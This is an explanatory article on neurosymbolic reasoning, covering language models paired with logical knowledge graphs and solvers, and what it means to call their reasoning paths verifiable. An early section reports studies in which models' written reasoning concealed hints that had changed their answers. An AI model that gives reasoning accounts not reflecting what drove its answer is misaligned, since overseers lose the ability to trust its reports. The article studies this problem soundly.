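# Language models with logical knowledge graphs and symbolic solvers: are their reasoning paths verifiable?

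## What is claimed when a reasoning path is called verifiable

Neurosymbolic reasoning systems answer questions by pairing a language model with a symbolic solver. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a text piece by piece. Given a question, it writes a plausible answer, often with steps that lead up to it. A symbolic solver is a program that uses fixed rules to derive conclusions from formulas or to test whether they can all be true at once. According to *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026), a university tutorial on such pairings, language models are fluent and flexible but unreliable at exact reasoning. Solvers are exact, and modern ones routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, but someone first has to state the problem formally, which few people can do.

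In a neurosymbolic system, the language model translates sentences into formulas. Both this step and the resulting formulas are called formalization. The solver then derives an answer, and the user receives it with a reasoning path, which is the record of premises and steps that the system presents as its grounds. Some systems place a knowledge graph between the text and the formulas. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations, so "Ana" and "the club" might be linked by "member of". A rule about all members does not fit naturally into such links because it is not about two particular entities, so a logical knowledge graph gives each rule and constraint its own node.

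Developers of these systems often describe the reasoning paths as verifiable. An example small enough to check by hand helps show how much they are claiming.

### The voting example

Take a text of three sentences: "All members who have paid may vote. Ana is a member and has paid. Ben is a member." First-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if", renders them as four formulas:

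```
1.  ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Paid(x) → MayVote(x))
2.  Member(ana)
3.  Paid(ana)
4.  Member(ben)
```

The sign ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then".

Formula 1 holds for every x, including Ana, so if Ana is a member and has paid, she may vote. By formulas 2 and 3, she is a member and has paid, so MayVote(ana) follows. A theorem prover such as Prover9 typically proves this by adding the denial, "Ana may not vote", to the four formulas and searching for a contradiction. Together with formula 1, the denial implies that Ana either is not a member or has not paid, which contradicts formulas 2 and 3.

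Ben's case is harder because the text leaves open whether he has paid. The formulas are true of a club where Ben has paid and may vote, and also of one where he has not paid and may not vote, so neither "Ben may vote" nor "Ben may not vote" follows from them. A solver that uses the open-world convention therefore returns "unknown". Under the closed-world convention, any statement that the system cannot derive counts as false. No formula yields Paid(ben), so MayVote(ben) cannot be derived either, and the solver returns "false".

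The right convention depends on the source. A secretary who finds no entry for Ben in a complete ledger of payments can fairly conclude that he has not paid, but someone who has read only three sentences cannot. Even if the text added "Ben has not paid", an open-world solver would still return "unknown", because formula 1 states what is enough for a vote and leaves open whether other people have one too. Most English speakers would take the original sentence to exclude those people. Whether the formula should also exclude them depends on what the English means, which a solver cannot determine.

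### Why the systems exist

A current language model can work through the voting example unaided and write out its steps, but those steps may not be what produced the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as that an expert favours option B, and looking at the cases where the hint changes the answer. If the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, it should mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints change answers without appearing in the reasoning, and that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then ran the test on 12 models with downloadable parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.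 The exact figures are uncertain, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, but the gap between the highest and lowest models is about four times as large.

Even when no hint has been planted, it is also hard to tell from written reasoning which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models from each point in their own written reasoning, 50 times per point, and counted how often they returned to the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two proposals to look for a mistake sounded almost alike, but the earlier one left this rate unchanged while the later one raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models, judging from the text alone, identified the influential steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best score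 possible given the noise in the measurements.

These measurements are recent. The first builders had cruder failures in mind, and *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example. GPT-4 had to judge from a few premises whether platypuses are reptiles. It wrote that the premises contained no evidence that they are, then concluded that the statement was false, although its reasoning supported only "uncertain". In the terms of the voting example, the model switched from an open-world assumption to a closed-world one.

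### The systems of 2023

LINC was one of three systems that year whose design later systems followed. Another, *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), divides the work into parsing the text, planning the steps and executing them. Earlier systems had the language model write a program, which required it to plan the steps, whereas SatLM has it do only the parsing. The model writes the constraints in Python-style code, and Z3, a solver that handles numbers as well as logic, looks for values that satisfy them. For example, given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, Z3 finds x = 2 and y = 1, so if the question asks for x − 2, the answer is 0. If the constraints conflict or allow several answers, the solver detects this and the system can decline to answer. Ye and colleagues guarantee correctness "with respect to the parsed specification".

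Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) called the reasoning of their system, *LOGIC-LM*, faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". They used four solvers and chose in advance which one would handle each set of test problems. Pyke, a program that chains rules together, handled facts and if-then rules, such as a rule that a light bulb glows whenever it is in a complete circuit. Prover9 handled formulas of first-order logic. The package python-constraint handled puzzles such as the order of five books on a shelf, written as variables with a short list of possible values. Z3 handled analytical problems from law-school admission tests. When a solver returned an error message, the language model used the message to try to repair its formulas. Pan and colleagues reported average accuracy gains of 39.2% over plain questioning and 18.4% over step-by-step prompting.

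LINC sent each problem to Prover9 in first-order logic, and Prover9 returned True, False, Uncertain, or an error if a formula broke the grammar. The language model translated each problem ten times, and the system took a majority vote over the results. It is therefore a little awkward to speak of *the* reasoning path, because the winning answer may rest on several different formalizations, and the outvoted answers had derivations too.

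A parallel line of work had language models follow paths in knowledge graphs without a solver. In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), the model proposes a sequence of relations, a search finds the chains of facts in the graph that fit it, and the model uses those chains to write the answer. In the paper's worked example, the question is who Alice's child is. The model proposes "married to, then father of", the graph shows that Alice is married to Bob and that Bob is the father of Charlie, and the model answers Charlie. This inference is not valid, because both facts can be true while Charlie is Bob's child from an earlier marriage. A path of true facts becomes a derivation only with a rule that licenses the last step, and there is none here. In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the model instead searches step by step, keeping a few promising paths each time.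 If the search reaches its depth limit without finding enough information, the model answers from what it learned in training.

*SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two lines of work. Its graph holds rules and constraints as well as facts, and it chooses a solver for each problem. According to the abstract, it offers "higher accuracy and verifiable reasoning paths". The paper opens with an example like Ben's, in which the text does not settle whether someone called Jamie won. A language model on its own guesses that Jamie did, which Fan and colleagues attribute to a closed-world assumption, while SymbolLKG returns "Unknown".

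### Five conditions in one word

Calling a reasoning path "verifiable" means that somebody can check something about it. There are five things to check, and each can fail while the other four hold.

1. *The premises come from the source, and none that matters is missing.* Failure: the language model adds Paid(ben), which no sentence states, and the solver derives that Ben may vote.
2. *The formulas mean what the sentences mean.* Failure: formula 1 has "or" where the text has "and", and Ben gets a vote for membership alone.
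3. *The conclusion follows from the formulas.* Failure: from the extra fact that Clara may vote, the system concludes that Clara has paid.
4. *This derivation produced the answer.* Failure: the solver stops at a misplaced bracket, the language model guesses that Ana may vote, and the guess appears under the formulas as if they had yielded it.
5. *The reported answer states the result.* Failure: the solver returns "unknown" for Ben, and the user reads "No, Ben may not vote."

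The guess about Ana happens to be right. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count it as a success.

The effect of a missing premise depends on whether the solver is open-world or closed-world, and on the question. In first-order logic, whatever follows from some of the premises follows from all of them, so losing Paid(ana) cannot make an open-world solver return a wrong "yes" or "no". It returns "unknown" instead. LINC's results with GPT-4 fit this. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, LINC returned Uncertain for 57% of the problems, compared with 41% when GPT-4 reasoned in words. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4 reasoning in words. With the same premise missing, a closed-world solver wrongly concludes that Ana may not vote. If a question asks what *could* be the case, as many law-school puzzles do,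 a missing constraint can make impossible arrangements look possible.

Some missing premises are ones that no author would think to write. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises state that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. Prover9 could not derive that Harry gained knowledge, because no formula stated that Harry is a person. A system that may use only what the text states will fail on such cases, while one that may add background knowledge needs some way to distinguish "Harry is a person" from "Ben has paid" when the same language model adds both.

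Failures of meaning are even harder to notice, because every formula can be well-formed. In another of LINC's problems, the text describes Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician, and the language model translated the whole description into one symbol, NaziGermanPolitician, so Prover9 could not derive that Schmidt was German. The voting example fails in the same way if "Ana is a member and has paid" becomes PaidMember(ana), because formula 1 uses Member and Paid and so never applies to Ana. Szeider lists such losses among the long-standing weaknesses of solvers, and remarks that almost no one can write the constraints that define a "fair" timetable, though everyone can describe one in words.

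A solver is useful for the step from formulas to conclusion. The slip about Clara is the fallacy of treating "if A then B" as "if B then A". GPT-4 committed this fallacy on a FOLIO problem about student visas. A correctly working solver avoids it, and some solvers also output a certificate, such as a proof, that a separate program can check.

Even a flawless proof does not show that the derivation caused the answer. For ordinary written reasoning, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information runs from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful when there is a shortcut from prompt to answer. On this account, reasoning is necessary if disturbing it changes the answer. The same test applies to the Ana example, where deleting Paid(ana) from the formulas and rerunning the system should change the answer to "unknown". If the answer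 stays "yes", either some other formula supports it or the language model is answering directly from the question. A system that can only print its solver's output passes this test by construction, but Think-on-Graph is not guaranteed to pass because it falls back on the model's own knowledge when the search fails.

The report to the user can be wrong even when a component is dedicated to producing it. In Logic-LM, a result interpreter translates the solver's output into English, using fixed rules when the translation is easy and a language model when it is not. Pan and colleagues give the example of the output "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3", which should become "the convertible is the oldest". The output doesn't state that 1 means the oldest, so the interpreter has to get this from the original problem. This adds another step at which the problem can be misread.

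### Valid and sound

The logical terms "valid" and "sound" separate some of these conditions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are actually true. If the text is mistaken and Ana never paid, the derivation of MayVote(ana) is still valid and the formulas still match the sentences, but the argument is unsound. No solver could detect this error, because a solver receives only the formulas.

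"Sound" also describes solvers and checkers that never accept a wrong result. Ye and colleagues call their solver sound in this sense because any assignment it returns satisfies the formulas. A sound solver still produces an unsound argument whenever it receives a false premise.

Fan and colleagues use "validity" and "soundness" in their ordinary senses, but not quite consistently. In their conclusion, they first say that SymbolLKG's proof traces make the reasoning process "transparent and logically sound". One paragraph later, they correctly say that the symbolic engine "guarantees validity (the structure of the argument) but not soundness" if the language model's reading of the text is flawed.

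Even so, "soundness" is a loose name for the problem they describe. A language model that misreads a sentence produces an unfaithful formalization, but the misread premise may still be true by luck. If the model invented Paid(ben) and Ben had in fact paid, the argument would be sound even though the premise was not in the source. The other limitations that Fan and colleagues list are vague or figurative language and the amount of computation required. Fan and colleagues do not discuss whether the derivation produced the answer or whether the reported answer states the result, though a user who is told that a reasoning path is verifiable would probably assume both.

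## Building a graph of facts, rules and constraints, and selecting premises from it

SymbolLKG selects the solver's premises before it chooses a solver. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, first turns the source text into a logical knowledge graph. The system then selects the part of the graph that seems relevant to the question. Either step can omit a premise, and the model can also add one that is not in the text.

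### From text to graph

The extraction prompt that Fan and colleagues use asks for four types of node. Entities are particular things, such as Ana. Concepts are classes, such as "member". Rules are implications, such as the one about members who have paid. Constraints restrict which combinations are possible, and the model must label each as arithmetic, ordering, all-different or generic. For every rule and constraint, the model writes a formula, a short description, the sentence it comes from, and the names of all the entities and concepts involved. These names become the links through which a later search can reach the rule.

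All of this is the model's judgment. Fan and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, but the model can still make the same mistake every time. A simple program could check one item, the quoted sentence, by searching for it in the text, but the prompt asks the model to check this itself.

A program merges duplicate nodes deterministically. It reduces the words in an entity's name to their dictionary forms, then feeds the name and the entity's type to SHA-256, a function that turns any string into a code of fixed length. The same string always gives the same code, so "The blue book" and "Blue Book" become one node. But the model chose both the name and the type. If it classes Ana as a "Person" in one sentence and a "Customer" in another, the codes differ and the facts about her are split between two nodes. Two different people called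 Ana would share one node, and one Ana's payment would count for the other. Fan and colleagues also say this step merges "The Beatles" and "the band Beatles". Reducing words to dictionary forms does not delete the word "band", so the two names get different codes unless something else removes it first.

### Anchors, hull and pruning

The selection begins with anchor nodes. An embedding model called BGE-M3 turns the question and every node into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A node becomes an anchor if the cosine similarity between its vector and the question's vector exceeds a threshold τ. An entity also becomes an anchor if its name matches a name in the question exactly:

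```
S_anchor = { v ∈ V : cos(v_q, h_v) > τ }  ∪  { v ∈ V_E : exactmatch(v.name, q) }
```

Here V is the set of all nodes, V_E the set of entities, q the question, v_q its vector and h_v the vector of node v. Comparing the vectors is plain arithmetic, although a trained network produces them.

A rule can govern an entity without sharing any words with the question, so similarity alone would miss it. SymbolLKG therefore adds every rule (V_R) and constraint (V_S) within k steps of an anchor, and Fan and colleagues call the result the "logical hull":

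```
S_tmp  = { u ∈ V_R ∪ V_S : dist(u, v) ≤ k for some v ∈ S_anchor }
S_hull = S_anchor ∪ S_tmp
```

Each step follows a "mentions", "is a" or "applies to" link, and k varies by dataset. For the question "May Ana vote?", Ana is an anchor. One step leads from Ana to the concept "member" and a second leads from "member" to the voting rule, so k = 2 is enough to reach the rule. With k = 1, the rule enters the hull only if its wording is similar enough to the question to make it an anchor too. The same graph, anchors and k always produce the same hull.

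The hull can be too large for the next stage, so a language model prunes it. The model receives the question and the candidate nodes and returns the identifiers of those it selects as relevant. It is instructed to keep whatever the question mentions and any rules that logically affect those things, and to exclude unrelated scenarios. It is also instructed not to explain its choices, so there is a record of which nodes it dropped but not of why. Selection is the last stage meant to leave anything out, because the prompt for writing Z3 code includes an instruction to encode everything received without judging relevance.

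### The claim of completeness

Fan and colleagues write that the hull "ensures Logical Completeness". For that to be true of the premises, the selected set would have to give the same answer as the whole text. The formula guarantees only that the hull contains every rule and constraint that is in the graph and within k steps of an anchor. The hull can therefore miss a rule that the model never extracted or one that is more than k steps away. If the model extracted the voting rule but left "member" off its list of names, the graph has no link from Ana to the rule. Taken literally, the formula also adds no further entities, so it does not guarantee that the hull includes a connecting fact about someone the question does not name. The pruning model can then remove a rule that the search found.

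Research on theorem provers has long dealt with the same problem, because a prover cannot search a very large collection of formulas in reasonable time. *Selection Strategies for Commonsense Knowledge* (Schon, 2022) describes SInE, a widely used selection method that counts how many formulas each symbol occurs in. By default, a symbol can select a formula only if no other symbol in that formula is rarer. In the voting example, selection for a proof of MayVote(ana) starts from the symbols MayVote and ana. MayVote occurs only in the voting rule and selects it. The name ana occurs in Member(ana) and Paid(ana), and selects both because their other symbols are at least as common. Selection has now reached Member too, but Member occurs in three formulas and ben in only one, so Member(ben) is left out and SInE has selected exactly the premises the proof needs.

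It works here, but Schon notes that such methods are usually incomplete. If they select too few formulas, the prover finds no proof, and if they select too many, it may run out of time. *Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning* (2014) describes methods for ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field, that extract a subset guaranteed to preserve all relevant consequences over a chosen vocabulary. The subset may be much larger than necessary, because finding the smallest one takes a lot of computation and is often undecidable. The guarantee also covers only the formulas in the collection, not sentences that nobody formalized. SymbolLKG has no comparable proof for its hull, and even if it did, pruning by a language model would invalidate the guarantee.

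### The office problem

The worked example in the SymbolLKG paper is a puzzle from the June 1991 law-school admission test. A firm has four offices, each with one computer and one printer, and it bought each machine in 1987, 1988 or 1989. Let C2 stand for the year in which it bought the computer in office 2, P2 for the year of the printer there, and so on. The text gives these conditions:

```
1.  C1 ≤ P1,  C2 ≤ P2,  C3 ≤ P3,  C4 ≤ P4
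2.  C2 = P1
3.  C3 = P4
4.  C2 ≠ C3
5.  C1 = 1988,  P3 = 1988
```

The question adds that C3 is earlier than P3 and asks which statement could be true: (A) C2 = 1987, (B) C2 = 1988, (C) C4 = 1988, (D) P4 = 1988 or (E) P4 = 1989.

Since P3 is 1988, C3 must be 1987. Condition 3 then requires P4 to be 1987 as well, which rules out D and E. C4 cannot be later than P4, so it is also 1987, which rules out C. Condition 4 requires C2 to differ from C3, which rules out A. Only B remains, and it is possible because every condition holds if C2, P1 and P2 are all 1988. Killoran, of the test-preparation company PowerScore, also gives B as the answer.

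In the log that Fan and colleagues print, the search produces 24 candidate nodes and the pruning model keeps 10, including C3 = P4 but not C2 = P1, although the text includes both. This may be because the search terms taken from the question include only office 3, while options A and B concern office 2.

The loss is harmless for this question, because condition 4 alone still prevents C2 from being 1987. Condition 2 would also have been enough without condition 4, because C2 equals P1, and P1 cannot be earlier than C1, which is 1988. If both conditions are missing, C2 can be 1987 and option A becomes possible too. The table shows how many assignments of years to all eight machines a solver would accept in each case.

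| Missing condition | Assignments accepted | Options that could be true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | B |
| C2 = P1 | 6 | B |
| C2 ≠ C3 | 3 | B |
| C2 = P1 and C2 ≠ C3 | 12 | A, B |
| C3 = P4 | 18 | B, C, D, E |

Without C2 = P1, then, half of the assignments that the solver accepts violate the text, and the answer is still B.

It is unclear whether the solver worked without this rule. The method section says the system expands the hull and then prunes it, but in the log the system prunes first and then searches the graph again from the 10 surviving nodes. This second search finds C2 ≠ C3 and ends with four rules and one constraint. C2 = P1 could be among the four rules, but the log does not list them all, and the printed Z3 program omits the lines that would show whether it was included.

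The only constraint may also be wrong. It is truncated in the log, where it begins "AllDifferent(Computer, Year1987, Year1988". If it means that the firm bought each computer in a different year, the model invented it, and it can't be satisfied, because there are four computers and only three years.

### What the retrieval scores measure

Fan and colleagues test retrieval on 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, two sets of questions whose answers require facts from several passages. They report Recall@2 and Recall@5, the shares of the supporting evidence found in the first two and first five items retrieved. The second row below gives the best score in each column among the other methods.

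| | 2Wiki, Recall@2 | 2Wiki, Recall@5 | HotpotQA, Recall@2 | HotpotQA, Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymbolLKG | 79.4 | 88.2 | 68.5 | 84.1 |
| Best other method | 75.3 | 93.4 | 67.9 | 83.0 |

SymbolLKG scores highest in three columns. Fan and colleagues attribute its lower score in the fourth to selecting evidence in a single pass, which "cannot re-introduce evidence rejected by the initial threshold". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the hull ensures completeness.

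The paper also defines recall in two ways. Its formula averages the share of supporting items found for each question, but the accompanying text describes the percentage of questions for which the system found all of them. If every HotpotQA question had two supporting passages, a score of 68.5% under the formula could mean that the system found both passages for 68.5% of the questions and neither for the rest, or both for only 37% and one for the rest. These are very different results, because a proof needs all its premises. *Graph Sequence Learning for Premise Selection* (2023) makes the same objection to methods that score each axiom independently.

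Even perfect recall of passages would not show that the premises are complete. A passage can rank in the top five even if the graph lacks a rule stated in it. Some necessary premises, such as "Harry is a person" in the example from LINC, are not in any passage. The retrieval test also does not include the logic puzzles, where losing a constraint does the most damage.

SymbolLKG is slow. It takes an average of 122.2 seconds per logic problem, including 29.0 to build the graph and 93.2 for the solver stage, where the model writes code and can retry up to three times. The averages range from 71.4 seconds on ProntoQA, a set of synthetic chains of deductions, to 166.5 on ProofWriter, a set of problems with facts and rules in English. Questions over several passages take between 166 and 407 seconds, nearly all of it to build the graph. Calls to the language model account for more than 99% of the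 time. Fan and colleagues estimate that an organization with a fixed set of documents could cut the time per question to about ten seconds by building the graph once and reusing it. This would not speed up logic puzzles, because each comes with its own text.

### Separating extraction errors from reasoning errors

SymbolLKG's scores do not show how many of its errors begin in the graph. A more informative design runs the same reasoner both on the true facts and on facts extracted by a language model. *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras, 2026) does this with CLUTRR, a set of short stories about families. Each story asks how two people are related, and the answer follows from a chain of 2 to 10 stated relationships. The reasoner, a neural network that works on graphs, answered 60.69% of the questions correctly with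 the true facts and 24.88% with facts extracted by Gemma 3 4B, a small language model. The reasoner therefore accounts for roughly 39 points of the shortfall from a perfect score, and extraction accounts for another 36.

The extracted facts included about 71% of the true ones on average. If a system caught each link independently with that probability, it would recover the whole chain for 50% of the two-link questions, 25% of the four-link questions and 3% of the ten-link questions. Kelesis and colleagues attribute the results to this kind of compounding, but it cannot fully explain them. With extracted facts, most of the small language models had trouble exceeding 5% accuracy even on two-link questions, and accuracy generally peaked at three or four links. Wrong facts also lowered accuracy. Gemma 3 4B answered 13.45% of questions correctly from the story alone, but only 1.64% when also given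 the facts it had extracted.

In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a component that learns a table of kinship rules answered every CLUTRR story of five to ten relations correctly when it was given the story's graph. Its only errors were on nine shorter stories for which the benchmark's own rules yield two different answers. When a language model with 7 billion parameters had to read the relations from the text, the combined system scored below the leading reasoning models. Because the reasoning component makes so few errors, nearly all of the combined system's errors come from reading the text.

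Family stories are short, and the extracting models in these two studies are small. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on 240 problems from six fields, including tax and procurement, with the facts scattered over several files. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 62.47% for identifying the necessary rules in the original documents, 60.43% for solving the problems with rules that experts had verified, and 55.29% for doing both tasks together. Verified rules improved its answers by only about five points, so missing rules explain only part of its errors. On tax problems, it scored 65.44% for identifying the rules and 85.89% for answering from the original documents. These two scores measure different outputs and come from separate runs, but they suggest that the office problem is not an isolated case and that models often reach the right answer without a complete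 list of the rules behind it.

Extraction can also leave out a lot without any warning. *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases* (2026) compares graphs of software extracted by a language model with graphs built by a rule-based parser. Across three code repositories, the language model processed only 65% to 81% of the files, while the parser skipped none in this way. In one repository of 1,210 files, the model's graph had 842 nodes and the parser's had 1,158. No parser for English is as reliable, so graphs extracted from ordinary text can't be checked for omissions by the same comparison.

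Checking the form of extracted items does not solve this. *ArticleMiner* (2026), a system that extracts data from scientific papers, rejects items that violate its schema. On one test set, 79% to 88% of the items it extracted with open-weight models were correct, but it found only 10% to 43% of the items it should have extracted. Validation cannot recover items that the model never proposed.

Some omissions can be detected when a system tries to derive an answer. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a "derivability check", which tests whether an answer follows from the selected facts. If a necessary fact is missing, the check fails. Such a check would not help in the office problem, because a missing constraint leaves more possibilities.

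False facts are harder to catch. When Jwa and colleagues planted one in the graph before selection, 97.9% of the affected CLUTRR questions got a wrong answer that no check detected, as did 41.1% and 43.1% on two other benchmarks. Their "consistency check" can find a contradiction only if a second chain of facts connects the same two entities. In their compact selections for WebQSP, a set of questions typed into a search engine, only 2.6% contained any fact with such a second chain, compared with 92.7% of the 100-fact selections from another method. This is a reason not to treat a minimal set of premises as ideal, as Fan and colleagues do when they call the hull "complete yet minimal". Redundant premises can expose a false one, and in the office problem they preserved the answer when a premise was missing. However, where a second chain did exist, the check also flagged 27.6% of the facts that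 nobody had confirmed as errors.

### Linking formulas to their sources

To check the premises, a person needs to know where each one came from. SymbolLKG stores a quoted sentence with every rule and constraint, but the model supplies the quotation. In *NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026), the system records the source itself. It divides the source documents into passages, and a language model translates each passage separately into a module of Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and rules. When Prolog runs a query, its trace records the module of every rule it used, which identifies the passage. The model cannot attribute a rule to the wrong passage, because it is given only one passage when it writes the module.

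The link shows which passage the model was reading when it wrote a rule, but the passage may not support the rule. In one of the paper's examples, the British government's website says that people who do not claim marriage allowance, and who were born before 6 April 1935 or have a partner who was, may be able to claim married couple's allowance. The module contains that rule and a second one, under which everybody else is *not* eligible. The model added the second rule because the prompt told it to include a negated version of every rule. As with Ben and the vote, many readers would take the exclusion for granted, but the sentence does not state it. The trace would still cite the passage as the source, so the reader has to open the passage to notice the addition.

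Gann and Gertz also have a method for handling missing facts about the user. If a rule depends on an unknown fact, such as the user's age, the system prompts the user for it. If the user cannot answer, the system runs the query once with the fact true and once with it false, and reports that it needs more information if the results differ. In Ben's case, it would prompt him to say whether he has paid, and without a reply it would return no decision. On ShARC, a set of questions about government rules, the system recognized 61% of the cases in which necessary information was missing, and its overall accuracy was 61.1%. The same language model without Prolog scored 19% and 42.8%. The system was also overcautious, requesting more information in 31% of the cases where the right answer was "yes". The method can detect a missing fact only if a rule mentions it, so it cannot find gaps caused by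 a missing rule.

To find a missing rule, someone has to check the text for sentences without a formula. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, supports this in a service that extracts rules from company documents and checks chatbot answers against them. AWS added references to the source document in February 2026 (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a report that breaks the document into numbered statements and shows which rules are based on each. One score rates how much of the document the rules cover, and another how accurately they represent it. If extraction had missed C2 = P1, such a report would show that statement without a formula. In the log, extraction found the rule but pruning removed it, so to show the omission the report would have to list the formulas that reached the solver as well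 as those in the graph.

Unstated premises, such as "Harry is a person", need their own label. *VeriCoT* (2025), a method for checking a language model's written reasoning, translates each step into logic and tests whether it follows from what came before. If a step does not follow, the method looks for additional premises in the supplied text or common sense. It marks the step as ungrounded if it finds none that suffice.

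## Choosing a solver for each problem, and measuring the choice

After a system selects its premises, it has to choose a solver. Solvers take input in different languages, and a language model writes some much better than others, so the choice affects whether the solver gets a usable problem. It can also change the answer reached from the same facts.

### What each solver accepts

Pyke accepts facts and if-then rules. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, note that it has no built-in way to express "either A or B but not both" and makes "there exists" hard to express. It can still represent a negative fact, because each fact carries a truth value. Prover9 accepts all of first-order logic, including equality, but is of little use for arithmetic. Z3 accepts most of the same formulas and also handles numbers, though the user must declare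 the type of every variable and function. In the notations that Lam and colleagues use, the voting rule looks like this:

```
Pyke      Member($x, True) && Paid($x, True) >>> MayVote($x, True)
Prover9   ∀x (Member(x) ∧ Paid(x) → MayVote(x))
Z3        ForAll([x], Implies(And(Member(x), Paid(x)), MayVote(x)))
```

Pyke applies rules to facts until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of rules to apply. Prover9 combines formulas in search of a proof. Z3 tests whether a set of formulas can all be true, so a program that must return "true", "false" or "unknown" runs it twice, once with the conclusion added to the premises and once with its denial added instead. The answer is "true" if only the denial is impossible, "false" if only the conclusion is impossible, and "unknown" if both are possible. If both are impossible, the premises contradict each other.

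MiniZinc is strictly a language for describing problems. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) calls it "solver-independent", meaning that different solvers can run the same description. It suits timetables, orderings and assignments, where each variable has a limited range of values. Two lines from the office problem would be:

```
var 1987..1989: C2;
constraint C2 != C3;
```

The solver behind MiniZinc then looks for an arrangement of years that satisfies every constraint. One valid arrangement in which a statement holds is enough to show that it could be true, but showing that it must be true requires checking every valid arrangement or proving that none makes it false.

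Many problems have no single correct solver because these languages overlap a great deal. A competent programmer could write the voting example in any of the four, for instance.

### Why the choice matters

Lam and colleagues had four language models translate the same problems for Z3, Prover9 and Pyke. They did not repair faulty formulas or guess an answer when a solver failed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the open-world version of ProofWriter.

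| Language model | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 95.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9 | 87.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0 | 62.5 | 36.7 |
| Command R+ | 87.0 | 56.7 | 51.5 |

All four models are now old, but their results show that the best solver depends on which language the model writes well. Prover9 is best for the two GPT models and Z3 for the other two, even though the problems and solvers are the same in every row. The solvers also fail differently. With GPT-4o, Pyke ran 99.8% of its translations but still gave a wrong answer on about a fifth of the problems. Z3 ran only 75.0% of its translations, but nearly all of those gave the right answer.

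A small change in a model can reverse the ranking. When Lam and colleagues tried to repeat SatLM's ProofWriter experiment, the share of translations that Z3 could run fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 had started leaving out a closing bracket.

Sometimes the solver limits how many problems can be solved. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) compares Python and Prolog programs that GPT-4o wrote to solve puzzles about who lives in which house. With three houses and two features per house, both versions solved 92.5% of the puzzles. With five houses and four features, the Python programs solved 62.5% and the Prolog programs solved none, because Prolog ran out of memory for its search.

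Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning*, had GPT-4 choose a symbolic language for each problem. The prompt describes what first-order logic, logic programming and Boolean satisfiability are each good for, and the problem then goes to Prover9, Pyke or Z3, depending on the choice. They compared this with using one solver for every problem and with choosing at random. LogicalDeduction consists of puzzles about the order of objects, and the mixed set has 100 problems from each of the three datasets.

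| Accuracy (%) | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | LogicalDeduction | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Pyke | 93.6 | 78.8 | 36.3 | 69.3 |
| Always Prover9 | 98.8 | 95.5 | 42.0 | 79.7 |
| Always Z3 | 80.6 | 63.8 | 90.0 | 78.7 |
| Random choice | 88.8 | 77.5 | 53.3 | 70.7 |
| Choice by GPT-4 | 99.8 | 96.0 | 91.3 | 96.0 |

On the mixed set, letting GPT-4 choose the solver for each problem scored 16.3 points higher than using the best single solver. The abstract gives the improvement over first-order logic as 25%, but that figure matches the gain over choosing solvers at random.

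Some of the answers counted as correct appear to be guesses. On LogicalDeduction, Prover9 could run only 32% of the translations and was right on 88.75% of those, or 28.4% of all the problems. Adding a random guess among five options for every problem that did not run gives exactly the reported 42.0%, and the other rows for the three datasets fit the same rule. If the scores were computed this way, about a third of the correct answers credited to Prover9 on LogicalDeduction have no derivation behind them. When GPT-4 chose the solver, the score depended much less on guessing, because the solver could run 96.3% of the translations.

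Wang and colleagues' results mostly support the claim that each dataset has its own best language, which is weaker than their conclusion that each problem does. A fixed rule that sent all of ProntoQA and ProofWriter to Prover9 and all of LogicalDeduction to Z3 would score 94.8%, weighting the three full datasets equally. GPT-4's choices score 95.7% and Prover9 alone scores 78.8%, so about 94% of GPT-4's gain over Prover9 would come from recognizing the dataset.

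### Three routers

Fan and colleagues present the router in SymbolLKG as an improvement on systems that use one solver for a whole dataset. They say it analyzes the "topology" of the selected subgraph, meaning how its nodes connect. But the prompt they print gives a language model the question, the types of constraints found, the number of rules with one example, and the number of entities, without any of the links between nodes.

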